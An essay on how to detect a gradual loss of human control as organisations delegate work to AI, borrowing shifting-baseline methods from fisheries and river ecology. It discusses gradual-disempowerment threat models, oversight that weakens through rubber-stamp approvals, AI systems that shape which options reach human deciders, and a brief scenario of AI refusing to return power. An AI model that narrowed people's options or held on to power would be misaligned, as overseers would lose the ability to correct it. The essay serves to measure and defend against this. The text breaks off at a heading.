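# Detecting Gradual Loss of Human Control as Work Is Delegated to AI: Methods from the Study of Shifting Baselines

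## How small, acceptable steps can add up to a loss of human control

In shifting baseline syndrome, people gradually come to accept worse conditions as normal because they never knew the earlier ones or have forgotten them. The term comes from fisheries science, where experts can assess a fish stock honestly every year for a whole career and still miss most of its decline. Ecologists have since found ways to reconstruct the declines that were missed, for instance from old logbooks and interviews with retired fishers.

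Some AI researchers now worry about a similar decline. Companies, hospitals and governments hand tasks to AI systems one at a time. Each handover may be sensible on its own, and the people who approve it compare it with the arrangement just before it. After enough of these steps, people may no longer be able to see, judge or change what AI systems do on their behalf, although nobody decided that this should happen. Ecological methods look useful for detecting this kind of loss, but the case for them so far rests on analogy, and nobody has validated one for this purpose.

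### The shifting baseline in fisheries

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the mechanism in a short 1995 essay, "Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries". A young scientist takes the size and species mix of fish stocks at the start of her career as the baseline. Over the next few decades she measures decline against it, and she may measure it well. When she retires, her successor takes the smaller stocks he starts with as his baseline, so his assessment doesn't count earlier losses, and the same happens with his own successor.

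Suppose a fish stock falls by 40% during each of three scientists' successive careers. About 22% of the original fish remain at the end (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), yet no scientist has recorded a loss of more than 40%. Pauly pointed out that people who work from a shifted baseline underestimate the losses from overfishing and set rebuilding targets too low.

His example was the bluefin tuna of the Kattegat, the strait between Denmark and Sweden. In the 1920s a colleague's grandfather set mackerel nets there and was annoyed that bluefin tuna, which had no market at the time, kept getting tangled in them. By the 1990s the species had vanished from much of the region, but a scientist who had started work in the 1970s would have had little reason to list it as missing. The grandfather's complaint contained information that the scientist's data did not, and fisheries science had no routine way of using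 it. Years later, in Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*, Pauly objected that many fisheries scientists still dismiss information about the past as anecdotal. Monbiot, a British writer, argued that conservationists in Britain protect a countryside that sheep have already emptied of birds and insects, because everyone now takes it for nature.

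The 1995 essay contained only an argument and an anecdote, so later researchers had to test whether people's baselines do move in this way.

### Delegation and oversight

Delegation means giving an AI system a task or decision that a person used to carry out. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines careful delegation as a series of decisions that assign tasks and also transfer authority, responsibility and accountability. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to execute a task on a user's behalf.

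Delegated authority matters most with AI agents, which take a goal in ordinary language, plan the steps and carry them out. Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a user who gives an agent a goal also gives it room to decide how to pursue it. A clerk who asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula still makes nearly all the decisions. If the clerk instead tells an agent to deal with the overdue invoices, the agent makes many of them, such as which customers get a second reminder and which get a lawyer's letter, and the clerk may not notice that these were decisions.

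Human oversight is people's practical ability to see what an AI system does, judge it, and change or stop it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe it as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when necessary. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the frequency or severity of harm. To intervene, a person needs enough understanding to recognize that something is wrong and enough power to act on it. A radiologist who signs off an AI-written report has neither if she has no time to look at the scan and cannot amend the text in the software, but she is still responsible for the report. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight of this sort produces an illusion of control.

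Delegation can weaken oversight because people have fewer occasions to check the work and may also become worse at checking it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the second problem to an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready the operator is when the system fails. Users of AI agents also get frequent requests for permission, and many stop reading what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues are arguing a position, and much of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation, along with early findings on agents. Still, the evidence suggests that progress in AI will not repair oversight by itself. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) goes further and argues that a better system can weaken oversight,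 because the reviewer has less first-hand command of the work and misses the system's errors.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reviewed the discussion and found that researchers do not agree on what "control" means. Anyone who wants to measure control has to define it first.

### The gradual disempowerment thesis

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the best-known statement of this worry for society as a whole in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that even incremental improvements in AI, without a sudden takeover, can undermine human influence over the large systems society depends on, including the economy, culture and nation-states. They think this loss could become effectively irreversible, which they consider an existential catastrophe.

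The main premise is that people have influence both explicitly, through voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions need them in order to function. A state that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants has a reason to keep them alive, educated and reasonably content, whatever its rulers would prefer. A firm that needs workers has to offer them something. On this view, these incentives weaken once AI systems do the work. Elections and markets may carry on as before but give people less influence. Kulveit and colleagues add that the losses can reinforce one another, since economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural change alters how people vote and spend.

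*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests one way this could start from ordinary office decisions. Before people compete with autonomous agents, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI working together. If such teams produce work that departs from what people on their own would have valued, and win anyway because they are faster or cheaper, then a growing share of important work departs from human values too. This is a conjecture, which the study offers as a link between its findings and the larger thesis.

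Critics have attacked the premise. Rob Wiblin, interviewing David Duvenaud, who helped develop the thesis, asked why owning the AI systems would not protect people enough, since the profits would go to them and make them richer and in a sense more powerful than before. One answer is that people can hold legal title to something without having a real say in it. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, as its medieval forerunners did. Medieval kings had a large say in the rates and could spend the money, while the present king has neither power. However, English kings lost their powers publicly, through civil war and deposition, so the example shows that rulers can keep formal power after losing real power, but gives no reason to think that this happens unnoticed.

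A more serious objection also depends on whether people would notice. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that people can respond to a slow problem as it emerges, whereas a sudden takeover might leave them no time. They would have years to study a gradual loss of influence, with powerful AI to help them, and would respond far better then than they could today. He concludes that much of the work can wait. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a related objection from sociology. He observes that the feedback loops in the gradual scenarios all make matters worse, and none counteract the loss. People appear in these scenarios as onlookers, but historically they have resisted. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI.

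But resistance and repair both require somebody to notice a loss. Jedlička himself stresses that people respond more to their interpretation of a situation than to its objective state. A weaver who has lost his job knows it, but a department's staff may not notice that they can no longer tell a good AI decision from a bad one, especially if most of them arrived after the change. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the same point about armed forces, where subtle decreases in human control might go undetected until people have already ceded authority. Davidson's argument for waiting is therefore good only if somebody is measuring human control in the meantime.

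### A rule that every cut can pass

A careful organization could fail to notice a loss of control that happens in small steps. Suppose an insurer has people independently review 1,000 AI decisions each quarter. To protect this review, management allows any change that keeps the number of reviews within 5% of the previous quarter's. Each quarter, a team proposes a 4% cut with a decent reason, and management approves it. After *n* quarters, the number of reviews is 0.96 to the power *n* times the original.

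| Quarter | Reviews remaining | Cut compared with last quarter | Loss since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 960 | 4% | 4% |
| 5 | 815 | 4% | 18% |
| 10 | 665 | 4% | 34% |
| 15 | 542 | 4% | 46% |
| 20 | 442 | 4% | 56% |

After five years, 44% of the original review remains, and the organization has never broken its rule. The cuts also shrink in absolute terms, from 40 reviews in the first to 18 in the twentieth, so the later proposals look more modest than the early ones.

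The rule fails because it uses a rolling baseline, which resets each quarter to include the previous cut. If the baseline were fixed at the starting level, the same 5% tolerance would have stopped the second cut, which brings review down to about 92%. A stricter tolerance with a rolling baseline would delay the loss but not prevent it. If the rule allowed only 2%, teams could still cut 1% a quarter, and the organization would lose half its review in about 17 years instead of a little over four.

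Staff turnover also introduces Pauly's mechanism. A manager who joins after quarter 10 finds 665 reviews and takes that number as normal. Ten quarters later, she can truthfully report that reviews have fallen by about a third, but she doesn't count the 335 lost before she joined.

In this example, the insurer gave up more than half of its human review without ever deciding to, and every step complied with a rule meant to prevent large losses. The remaining 442 reviews may still be enough, either because the AI system has improved so much or because the first 1,000 were a formality.

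A single check at launch has a related weakness, which is that later use changes what it measured. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers a system that can only give advice. The system's influence grows as its user stops second-guessing it, and its own answers affect how quickly that happens. An assessor could correctly find at launch that no single answer could do much harm, but that finding may not hold once the user questions the answers less.

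### Where the comparison with ecology holds, and where it fails

The two problems are most alike in how small losses accumulate, observers turn over and records have gaps. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) reports on a hospital that introduced RadPlan, an AI tool for planning radiation treatment. Adoption was quick and the productivity figures were excellent ("These numbers are gold", one administrator told the researchers). But a few clinicians felt uneasy, and one spoke of "shortcuts creeping in". The researchers expected the tool to harm mainly staff without a strong baseline from before its introduction, such as newer dosimetrists (specialists who plan radiation doses) who had not yet fully learned to plan by hand. Like Pauly's young scientist, these dosimetrists lack a memory of how things were before, but they are worse off in one respect because they also lack a skill.

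Records fail in a similar way when they start too late. Fisheries agencies often started their surveys after heavy fishing had begun. Likewise, an office that starts logging human corrections on the day it installs an AI system has no data on how its staff caught mistakes before then.

The comparison is weak in other respects. One is that people choose to delegate, whereas no fisher set out to empty the Kattegat of tuna. The participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) had clear and varied views about how much work an AI system should do, how closely people should stay involved and who should keep the important decisions. They wanted to keep some activities because they enjoyed them. A fall in human involvement may be what people wanted, and counting tasks does not distinguish that from an erosion of control.

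Almost anyone would count a collapsed fish stock as a loss, but delegation often brings benefits. Davidson argues that handing decisions to AI systems could be a very good outcome if those systems are aligned, meaning that they reliably pursue what people want, and that refusing to do so could be a grave mistake. His argument depends heavily on the systems being aligned. But he is right that detecting a decline in human involvement does not by itself establish harm, which requires a separate argument that the oversight was worth keeping.

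AI also changes faster than fish stocks, which usually decline over years or decades, slowly enough for a yearly survey to build up a series. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the strongest GPT-4 baseline scored 39% in late 2023 and the leading model of 2026 scores about 94%, according to the World Economic Forum. An organization may replace its AI system and redesign the jobs around it before an annual audit has produced three data points.

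Human oversight also has no natural state to use as a baseline. Ecologists can at least ask what a fish stock would look like if nobody fished it, though that is hard to estimate. An insurance office has no equivalent, because even before AI its human checks were uneven, some were for show, and older software already made some of the decisions. Whoever picks a reference point for oversight is therefore choosing a standard and will have to defend it.

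Perhaps the most awkward difference is that, with AI, the decline may also affect the people who are supposed to report it. A marine biologist does not get worse at counting tuna as the tuna disappear. But if Mitchell and colleagues are right, a reviewer who has spent three years approving an agent's work may have lost some of the skill needed to tell that the reviews have become worse.

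## Deciding what to measure: human control, not the amount of AI use

An organization can't tell whether it is losing control just by measuring how much it uses AI. If it is worried about losing control, it will probably start with that measure, because the software already logs it. A benefits office that finds, for example, that an AI system drafts 90% of its decisions still doesn't know whether its caseworkers have more or less say over those decisions than before.

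Suppose two benefits offices both report 90% AI adoption. In one, the caseworkers wrote the rules the system applies, they read the claimant's file before signing, and they spend the time they save on complicated claims. In the other, a supplier sets the rules, caseworkers have two minutes per claim, and hardly anyone remembers how to work out an award by hand. If the better office slowly turned into the worse one, its adoption figure would stay at 90%.

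### The objection to adoption figures

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short post on an AI safety research forum, objects to many proposals for tracking gradual disempowerment. It argues that even if everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered in any important sense, and many of them would be pleased.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes a study that supports the objection, in which Randazzo and colleagues (2025) observed management consultants using generative AI. One group gave the AI selected subtasks, kept the judgement for themselves and got better at their own field. A second group worked with it at every stage, probing and checking its answers, and became skilled at using AI. A third group handed over both the analysis and the evaluation. They worked quickly, but their results lacked depth and they gained neither kind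 of skill. A count of AI users would put all these consultants in one category. Measuring how heavily they used AI would not help much either, because heavy use came with new skills in the second group but not in the third.

Usage figures can also miss a loss of skill. In trials, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave people an AI assistant for fraction problems and then withdrew it without warning. These people solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. A usage log would have recorded only that people used the assistant, not that they scored lower without it. Fraction problems are, however, very different from a caseworker's job.

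Adoption figures still have a use, because they show where to look. The post's remedy is to keep them and interpret them with the help of other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job or sector. It also suggests some signs of disempowerment to look for:

- People can no longer predict important features of what a system will do. An artist who can realize a particular vision has more power in this sense than one who prompts an image generator and picks from the results.
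- People report that they feel disempowered.
- Reviewers approve AI decisions without really checking them, which an organization can discover by sending them cases they ought to flag.

The post also discusses formal measures of power, which roughly count how many different outcomes a person could bring about. According to the post, these measures can mislead, because someone with a remote control for the universe could in principle bring about many outcomes but isn't very powerful without knowing what the buttons do.

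Self-reports are the easiest of these signs to collect and probably the least reliable for detecting a slow loss of control. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the research organization RAND, suggests in its *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that losing the ability to decide might feel like a convenience or a relief. He also feels that AI has increased his own agency, because he can now write apps and build simulations, and he may well be right. But someone who had lost control could give an interviewer the same satisfied answer.

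Sending reviewers test cases is more informative. However, a commenter on the post objected that such tests mostly find failures the testers expect and don't cover the institution around the reviewer. A caseworker may correctly flag a wrong decision, but the office may still respond too slowly, or avoid responding because it fears liability. A measure of control therefore has to include what happens after someone notices a mistake.

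### What it means to be in control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* proposes a definition that can support such a measure. People are in control if they can choose realistic goals that would not come about anyway, and then reliably achieve them. Nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun comes up whatever people do. A lottery winner didn't control the draw, because she could not reliably win again. The definition also requires people to set the goals themselves, so someone who gets excellent help pursuing goals that another party chose is not in control.

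On this definition, people can delegate work without losing control. A delivery company lets its drivers decide how to drive and unload, but still controls whether the parcels arrive. Similarly, a benefits office could let an AI system draft every letter and still control whether eligible people get the right money on time.

The answer also depends on whose control is being measured, and over what. Klarna, a payments company, reported in 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats. The assistant resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with an average of eleven for staff, and Klarna slowed its hiring. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the company went back to hiring people. Its customer service department had lost capacity while the usage and speed figures looked excellent. But Klarna's managers kept control at a higher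 level, because they noticed the problem and changed course. In a benefits office, managers could gain control while caseworkers lose it, or both could gain control while claimants lose it.

The paper lists four things people need to be in control. They must be able to set goals and change them when circumstances change. They also need a working control loop, in which they sense what is happening, decide what to do, intervene, and then look again.

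Another requirement is enough capacity to deal with whatever the environment produces, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called "requisite variety". A heater that copes with a mild winter may fail in a blizzard, either because it isn't powerful enough or because its owner has capped its power to save fuel. The paper therefore distinguishes the capacity a system has from the capacity it will actually use. An office with twenty qualified reviewers has plenty of capacity, but uses almost none of it if no reviewer has time to open a file.

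Finally, the goals of the parts have to fit the goals of the whole. If a delivery company pays a bonus for every barcode scanned at the right address, a driver can scan the barcode and keep the parcel. The paper's example is more serious. Between 2013 and 2019, AI systems in the Netherlands flagged applicants for childcare benefits as high-risk in a discriminatory way. Thousands of families faced false accusations of fraud, yet a count of flagged applicants would have made the system look productive. Presumably, according to the paper, the system picked out features related to nationality and income patterns.

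### Four questions for a team

These requirements are abstract, but a team can turn them into questions that an outsider could check.

The history of the system's instructions and thresholds shows who sets its goal. Suppose a supplier's software update lowers the threshold for flagging a claim as suspected fraud, and the benefits office finds out from angry claimants. The supplier is then setting a goal that the office believes it sets itself. It also matters whether the office could get the change reversed.

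An organization chart is poor evidence of who sees the results of AI work, because the approvers it lists may never see what is released. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea ran a promotion with an AI-generated slogan that many people took as mocking victims of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* reports that seven people took part in a four-stage approval process and that some of them signed off without opening the attachments. Somebody reportedly added the slogan later and never submitted it for approval.

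One measure of human control is who can intervene before a mistake causes harm. The time available varies with the decision. A caseworker may have the authority to reverse any decision but need six weeks to do it, which is too late for a claimant whose rent is due on Friday.

People could resume the work only if they had the skill, the records, working software and enough staff. The paper recommends that organizations give AI systems more responsibility in small, reversible steps and keep a fallback for the capacities the AI supplies. An office doesn't know whether its fallback plan would work if no one there has carried it out recently.

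The definition has a weakness for detecting slow change, because people can achieve their goals more reliably by lowering them. Suppose an AI system handles disability claims badly, and managers gradually come to regard a twelve-week wait as normal. If they make twelve weeks the official target and meet it every month, they have set an attainable goal and achieved it. The paper treats this kind of gradual shift as a loss of control when the new goals undermine more important ones, but recognizing the loss depends on someone remembering what those more important goals were. This is the same shifting baseline problem found in fisheries, applied to goals instead of fish, and an office can guard against it by keeping a dated written record of its goals.

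### Counting who can decide

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by RAND, builds its model on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. The model's basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group of decision-makers that can settle an outcome by agreeing among themselves. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would no longer be decisive after losing any one member.

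The model has three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition, meaning how many members are people and how many are AI systems. Moon and Boudreaux argue that the same metrics can apply to very different decisions, which would allow comparisons between them.

Suppose a panel with five seats hears appeals against benefits decisions and decides by majority. Any three members who agree can settle an appeal, so each of the 10 possible groups of three is a minimal coalition. If AI systems take *k* of the seats, the number of all-human minimal coalitions is the number of ways to choose three people from the remaining 5 − *k*.

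| AI seats | Human seats | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The first AI seat has only a fifth of the votes, but it removes six of the ten ways people can settle an appeal by themselves. With two AI seats, people still have a majority, but they can decide alone only if all three agree. With three, the AI systems can settle every appeal without any human votes. These effects don't show up in the number of human seats, which falls by one each time, or in the size of the minimal coalitions, which stays at three in every row.

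Even the panel's composition can understate the change, because it counts the AI seats as separate members. Two seats that run the same model will often vote alike. Suppose they always do, and the three people vote independently, each equally likely to go either way. The AI pair is then on the winning side in seven cases out of eight (87.5%), because it needs only one person to agree with it. In a panel of five independent voters, each member is on the winning side in 11 cases out of 16 (about 69%).

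### How AI can take decisions away from people

In the panel example, AI systems gain votes. Moon and Boudreaux call this AI enfranchisement. They describe two other ways AI can reduce human agency, and these affect the numbers differently.

Human disenfranchisement means that fewer people take part in decisions. For example, the benefits office might cut its panel from five people to three because an AI system now settles the simple appeals. The panel would then have three minimal coalitions of two members instead of ten coalitions of three. All the members are human, so the composition looks perfect. The panel's figures leave out the appeals that the AI system settles alone, so the office would have to count those separately.

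Under agenda control, an AI system shapes which options reach the people who decide. Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the pathways, because people don't know about the options that the AI has excluded. Suppose the panel also awards hardship grants, and all five members are people. An AI system reads 200 applications and gives the panel a shortlist of 20. The panel still has its ten all-human minimal coalitions, and its members may argue long and carefully over each grant, but no group of them can fund any of the 180 applicants left off the list.

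The count misses this because it starts with the shortlist. If it started with all 200 applications and included only groups that could secure a grant for any given applicant, no all-human group would qualify, since the AI system would first have to shortlist the applicant. The same panel would then score zero instead of ten. Giving members the right to call up any application would formally restore the score to ten. For that right to make a practical difference, members would also need time to review applications, and perhaps a random sample of the rejected ones.

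In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. An AI system that settled every question alone would fit this description, but so would a panel of five people who must decide unanimously, since its only decisive coalition is the whole panel. Counting coalitions is therefore of little use unless we also know who or what is in them.

Boudreaux gives several reasons why people might be unable to leave such an end state. AI systems would have to agree to return power, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. An ordinary office could face the skill and cost problems much earlier, without any AI system refusing to return power.

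Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations track the composition of decisive coalitions over time and assess their own ability to restore human decision-making. For high-stakes areas such as military applications, they want policymakers to consider minimum requirements for human participation. In June 2026, Boudreaux said that RAND was also developing "agency audits". Governments, companies and researchers could use these to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making, much as they already assess its effect on cyberattacks or biological risks.

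The model is useful mainly because it turns a vague worry into something that can be counted. It doesn't show that AI has eroded anyone's agency. It works best where there is a known list of voters and a fixed rule, but most office decisions have neither, and adding up such counts across a whole society would be even harder.

### What EU law asks of human overseers

The EU's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty. Its rules on human oversight, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

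- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

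When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before the organization acts on it. Some police and migration work is exempt. The two-person requirement comes close to the minimum human participation that Moon and Boudreaux recommend.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of the organization that uses the system. The organization must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

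These articles deal quite well with who sees the results and who can intervene, but much less with who sets the goals. They don't require an office to show that its staff could do the work without the system, and they don't require anyone to measure whether oversight is getting weaker. An office that keeps its logs for only the required six months can't use them to compare this spring with last spring.

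The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, includes access to essential services under the December 2027 date, so that date would probably apply to a benefits office. *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, lists a later final deadline of 2 August 2030 for certain high-risk systems that public authorities use.

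### A short list for a benefits office

No single number covers all of this, and nobody has shown that any particular set of numbers detects a loss of control. The override rate, meaning the share of AI outputs that reviewers reject or change, is an obvious candidate but hard to interpret by itself. A benefits office that wanted to start now could track the following quantities separately for each type of decision, and interview caseworkers and claimants to find out what lies behind them:

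- the share of changes to the system's rules, thresholds and instructions that the office approved before they took effect;
- the share of AI-drafted decisions for which a caseworker opened the claimant's file before approving, and the time spent on each;
- how often caseworkers correctly predict the system's decision on a claim before they see it;
- the share of applications, in a random sample of those the system screened out, that caseworkers would have kept;
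- the share of known wrong decisions that the office corrected before the claimant lost money;
- the share of decisions that the system completes without any person's agreement;
- the number of caseworkers who have decided a full claim without AI in the past three months, and how many claims a day they could handle that way.

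## Choosing the reference point

To find out whether human control is shrinking, a benefits office that tracks these quantities has to choose a reference point, meaning the state against which it compares present conditions. Suppose its caseworkers open the claimant's file before approving 62% of the decisions that the AI system drafts. That is an improvement if they opened 50% of the files last year, but a steep fall if they opened 95% before the office bought the system. If office policy tells them to open every file, 62% falls short of the policy whatever the earlier rates were.

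### Four kinds of reference point

Ecologists who assess rivers have faced this choice for decades, and they have often used one phrase, "reference condition", for quite different things.

One possible reference point is a historical state, such as the river before intensive farming. For the office, this would be how it decided claims in the last full year before it introduced AI. This reference point captures the whole change and describes the office's own work. But someone has to reconstruct it from old files and memories, and the office may have handled different claims under different rules at the time.

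Ecologists can instead look for a minimally disturbed site, such as a similar river that people have barely touched, and survey it today with the same nets. An office could compare a team that uses AI with one that still decides the same type of claim without it. Both teams work under this year's law, so other explanations for a difference between them are easier to rule out. As undisturbed sites run out, ecologists settle for the least disturbed rivers that remain, which may be getting worse too. Some AI companies may already be in this position. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that people there review only a small part of what AI agents do, usually after other agents have checked it.

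For a river with a dam that nobody plans to remove, the best attainable state makes more sense as a reference point. The EU's water law, *Directive 2000/60/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2000), calls this "maximum ecological potential", meaning the life a heavily modified river could support if the dam stayed but people did everything possible to reduce the damage. The office could estimate its own version by giving a few experienced caseworkers all the time and records they want, then counting how many wrong AI drafts they catch. This is a fair comparison if nobody intends to go back to working without AI. However, the office would be estimating its own potential, and a low estimate would make its performance look better. The estimate would also fall if the experienced caseworkers lost their skills.

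A normative standard sets a required level regardless of what anyone did before. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

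The office might similarly require a caseworker to read the file before every refusal. Such a standard needs no historical data and doesn't drift by itself, but someone has to justify the level. It can also miss a decline, because an office required to do this for only 90% of refusals could fall from 99% to 91% and still pass. The standard may even cover the wrong thing, since an approval step can remain long after the approver has stopped understanding what she approves. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) describes fixed points of human involvement, such as a person "in the loop", as only partial forms of oversight.

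I expect most offices to need two reference points. They can compare current practice with their own earlier practice to measure change, and with a standard to judge whether their present level of human control is good enough.

### The ecological quality ratio

The water directive turns the comparison into a number, the ecological quality ratio:

ecological quality ratio = observed value ÷ reference value

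If undisturbed rivers of a certain type have 30 sensitive insect species and a survey of one such river finds 21, the ratio is 0.7. The ratio runs from 0 to 1 and is near 1 for rivers close to their reference condition. Because each type of river has its own reference value, countries can compare a mountain stream with a slow lowland river that never had as many species.

The same division works for oversight. If caseworkers caught 80% of wrong decisions before AI and catch 56% now, their ratio is 0.7. A tax office that went from 50% to 35% also has a ratio of 0.7. Both have lost 30% of their earlier ability, although the tax office was worse to begin with.

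A ratio of 0.7 can be called "good" or "bad" only after someone sets the boundaries between classes. The directive has five classes: high, good, moderate, poor and bad. Countries set the two upper boundaries together through an exercise called intercalibration. Each country applies its own survey methods to a shared set of sites that experts have picked as borderline cases. Organizations could do something similar by having their reviewers assess the same case files.

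The ratio is wrong if its reference value is wrong. If the caseworkers actually caught 70% of wrong decisions before AI, and the 80% was a guess, their ratio is 0.8. The directive therefore requires countries to measure enough undisturbed sites, or to model the reference from historical and other data. They may use expert judgement only if neither is possible. If a feature of a river varies too much naturally to give a reliable reference, they may leave it out but must state why.

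The directive also rates a river by the lower of its biological and physico-chemical results, so clean water doesn't make up for missing fish. An office could use the same rule so that long reading times don't make up for a low catch rate.

### Why a rolling baseline hides a steady decline

The ratio needs a fixed reference value. Many dashboards instead compare the latest figure with a recent average, which can hide a loss of any size.

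Suppose a measure falls by *d* points each period, and a manager compares it with the mean of the previous *w* periods. The earlier values are higher than the present one by *d*, 2*d*, and so on up to *wd*. The gap the manager sees is the mean of these differences:

visible gap = *d*(1 + 2 + … + *w*) ÷ *w* = *d*(*w* + 1) ÷ 2

The formula doesn't include the time since the decline began, so the gap is the same after five years as after one. The table shows a measure that starts at 100 after a stable year and then falls by 2 points a quarter. Its baseline is a four-quarter average.

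| Quarter | Measure | Mean of previous four quarters | Visible gap | Loss since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 92 | 97 | 5 | 8 |
| 8 | 84 | 89 | 5 | 16 |
| 12 | 76 | 81 | 5 | 24 |
| 20 | 60 | 65 | 5 | 40 |

An alarm set at 6 points would never go off, although the measure loses 40 points in five years. A three-year average would widen the gap to 13 points, but the gap would then stop growing. If the measure levelled off at 60, the four-quarter gap would close within a year, and the dashboard would no longer show a problem. The insurer that compared each quarter's reviews with the previous quarter's was using the shortest possible window, *w* = 1.

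A rolling baseline measures how fast things have changed recently. It is useful for catching a sudden break, such as a software update that halves the number of checks overnight, but it doesn't measure how far things have moved overall.

People can also move a baseline without calculating anything. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) use the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had openly documented erosion in the seals of its booster rockets, but each safe return made the next flight easier to approve. Launches had once required proof that they were safe, but by January 1986 people who urged caution had to prove that a launch was unsafe. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts. Barkett and colleagues argue that uneventful AI releases widen what counts as safe in the same way,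 especially since the industry has no mature standard and its current practice becomes the baseline. They chose *Challenger* and two other disasters because investigators had documented them well. These cases show how such drift works, but not how often it ends in disaster.

AI developers already face this choice when they assess a new model's marginal risk, the risk it adds relative to a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues report that the baseline may be human performance, an earlier state of the world, the developer's own previous model or competitors' models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers do not consistently specify which they use.

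With a moving baseline, small increases in risk can add up from model to model without any developer reporting a large one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a slippery slope. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis of company policies, warns that standards could also fall suddenly if one company lowers its safeguards and many others follow. Both papers are about the harm models might do rather than human oversight, but small losses of oversight can add up in the same way.

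### How quickly people's own baselines move

In Pauly's account of fisheries, the baseline shifts because newcomers never knew the earlier stocks. Ecologists call this generational amnesia. A study of weather suggests that people's sense of normal can shift much faster than generations turn over.

*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) used 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. The researchers counted the posts about weather in each county and week, and compared the week's temperature with the local average for the same time of year in 1981–1990. Because temperatures had changed more in some places and seasons than in others since then, they could test whether people still commented on the same temperature after living through several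 unusual years.

At first, unusual cold in an already cold season prompted more posts. After more than five years of it, people no longer found it remarkable. They seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the period two to four years earlier. Interest in unusual heat faded even faster, although that estimate is less precise.

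People had stopped remarking on extreme temperatures that still made them feel worse. To check whether the weather still bothered people, the study measured the mood of posts that didn't mention it. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure.

The researchers then applied the moving baseline to climate projections up to 2100 under a high-emissions scenario. The projected warming is very large relative to a fixed 1981–2010 baseline but stays only slightly above zero relative to the moving baseline, with which about 26% of years would seem cooler than expected.

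The study infers people's expectations indirectly, from what they post, so people may well have remembered the earlier weather and just stopped finding the new weather worth mentioning. It also covers only average temperatures, and Moore and colleagues think storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to. By analogy, staff might for years remember a scandal over a wrongly refused claim, but get used to reviews that become a few seconds shorter each month. Nobody has shown that reviewers adjust as quickly as Twitter users. If they did, even a caseworker who had been there all along could come to see a two-minute review as normal within about five years.

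### The start date can reverse a trend

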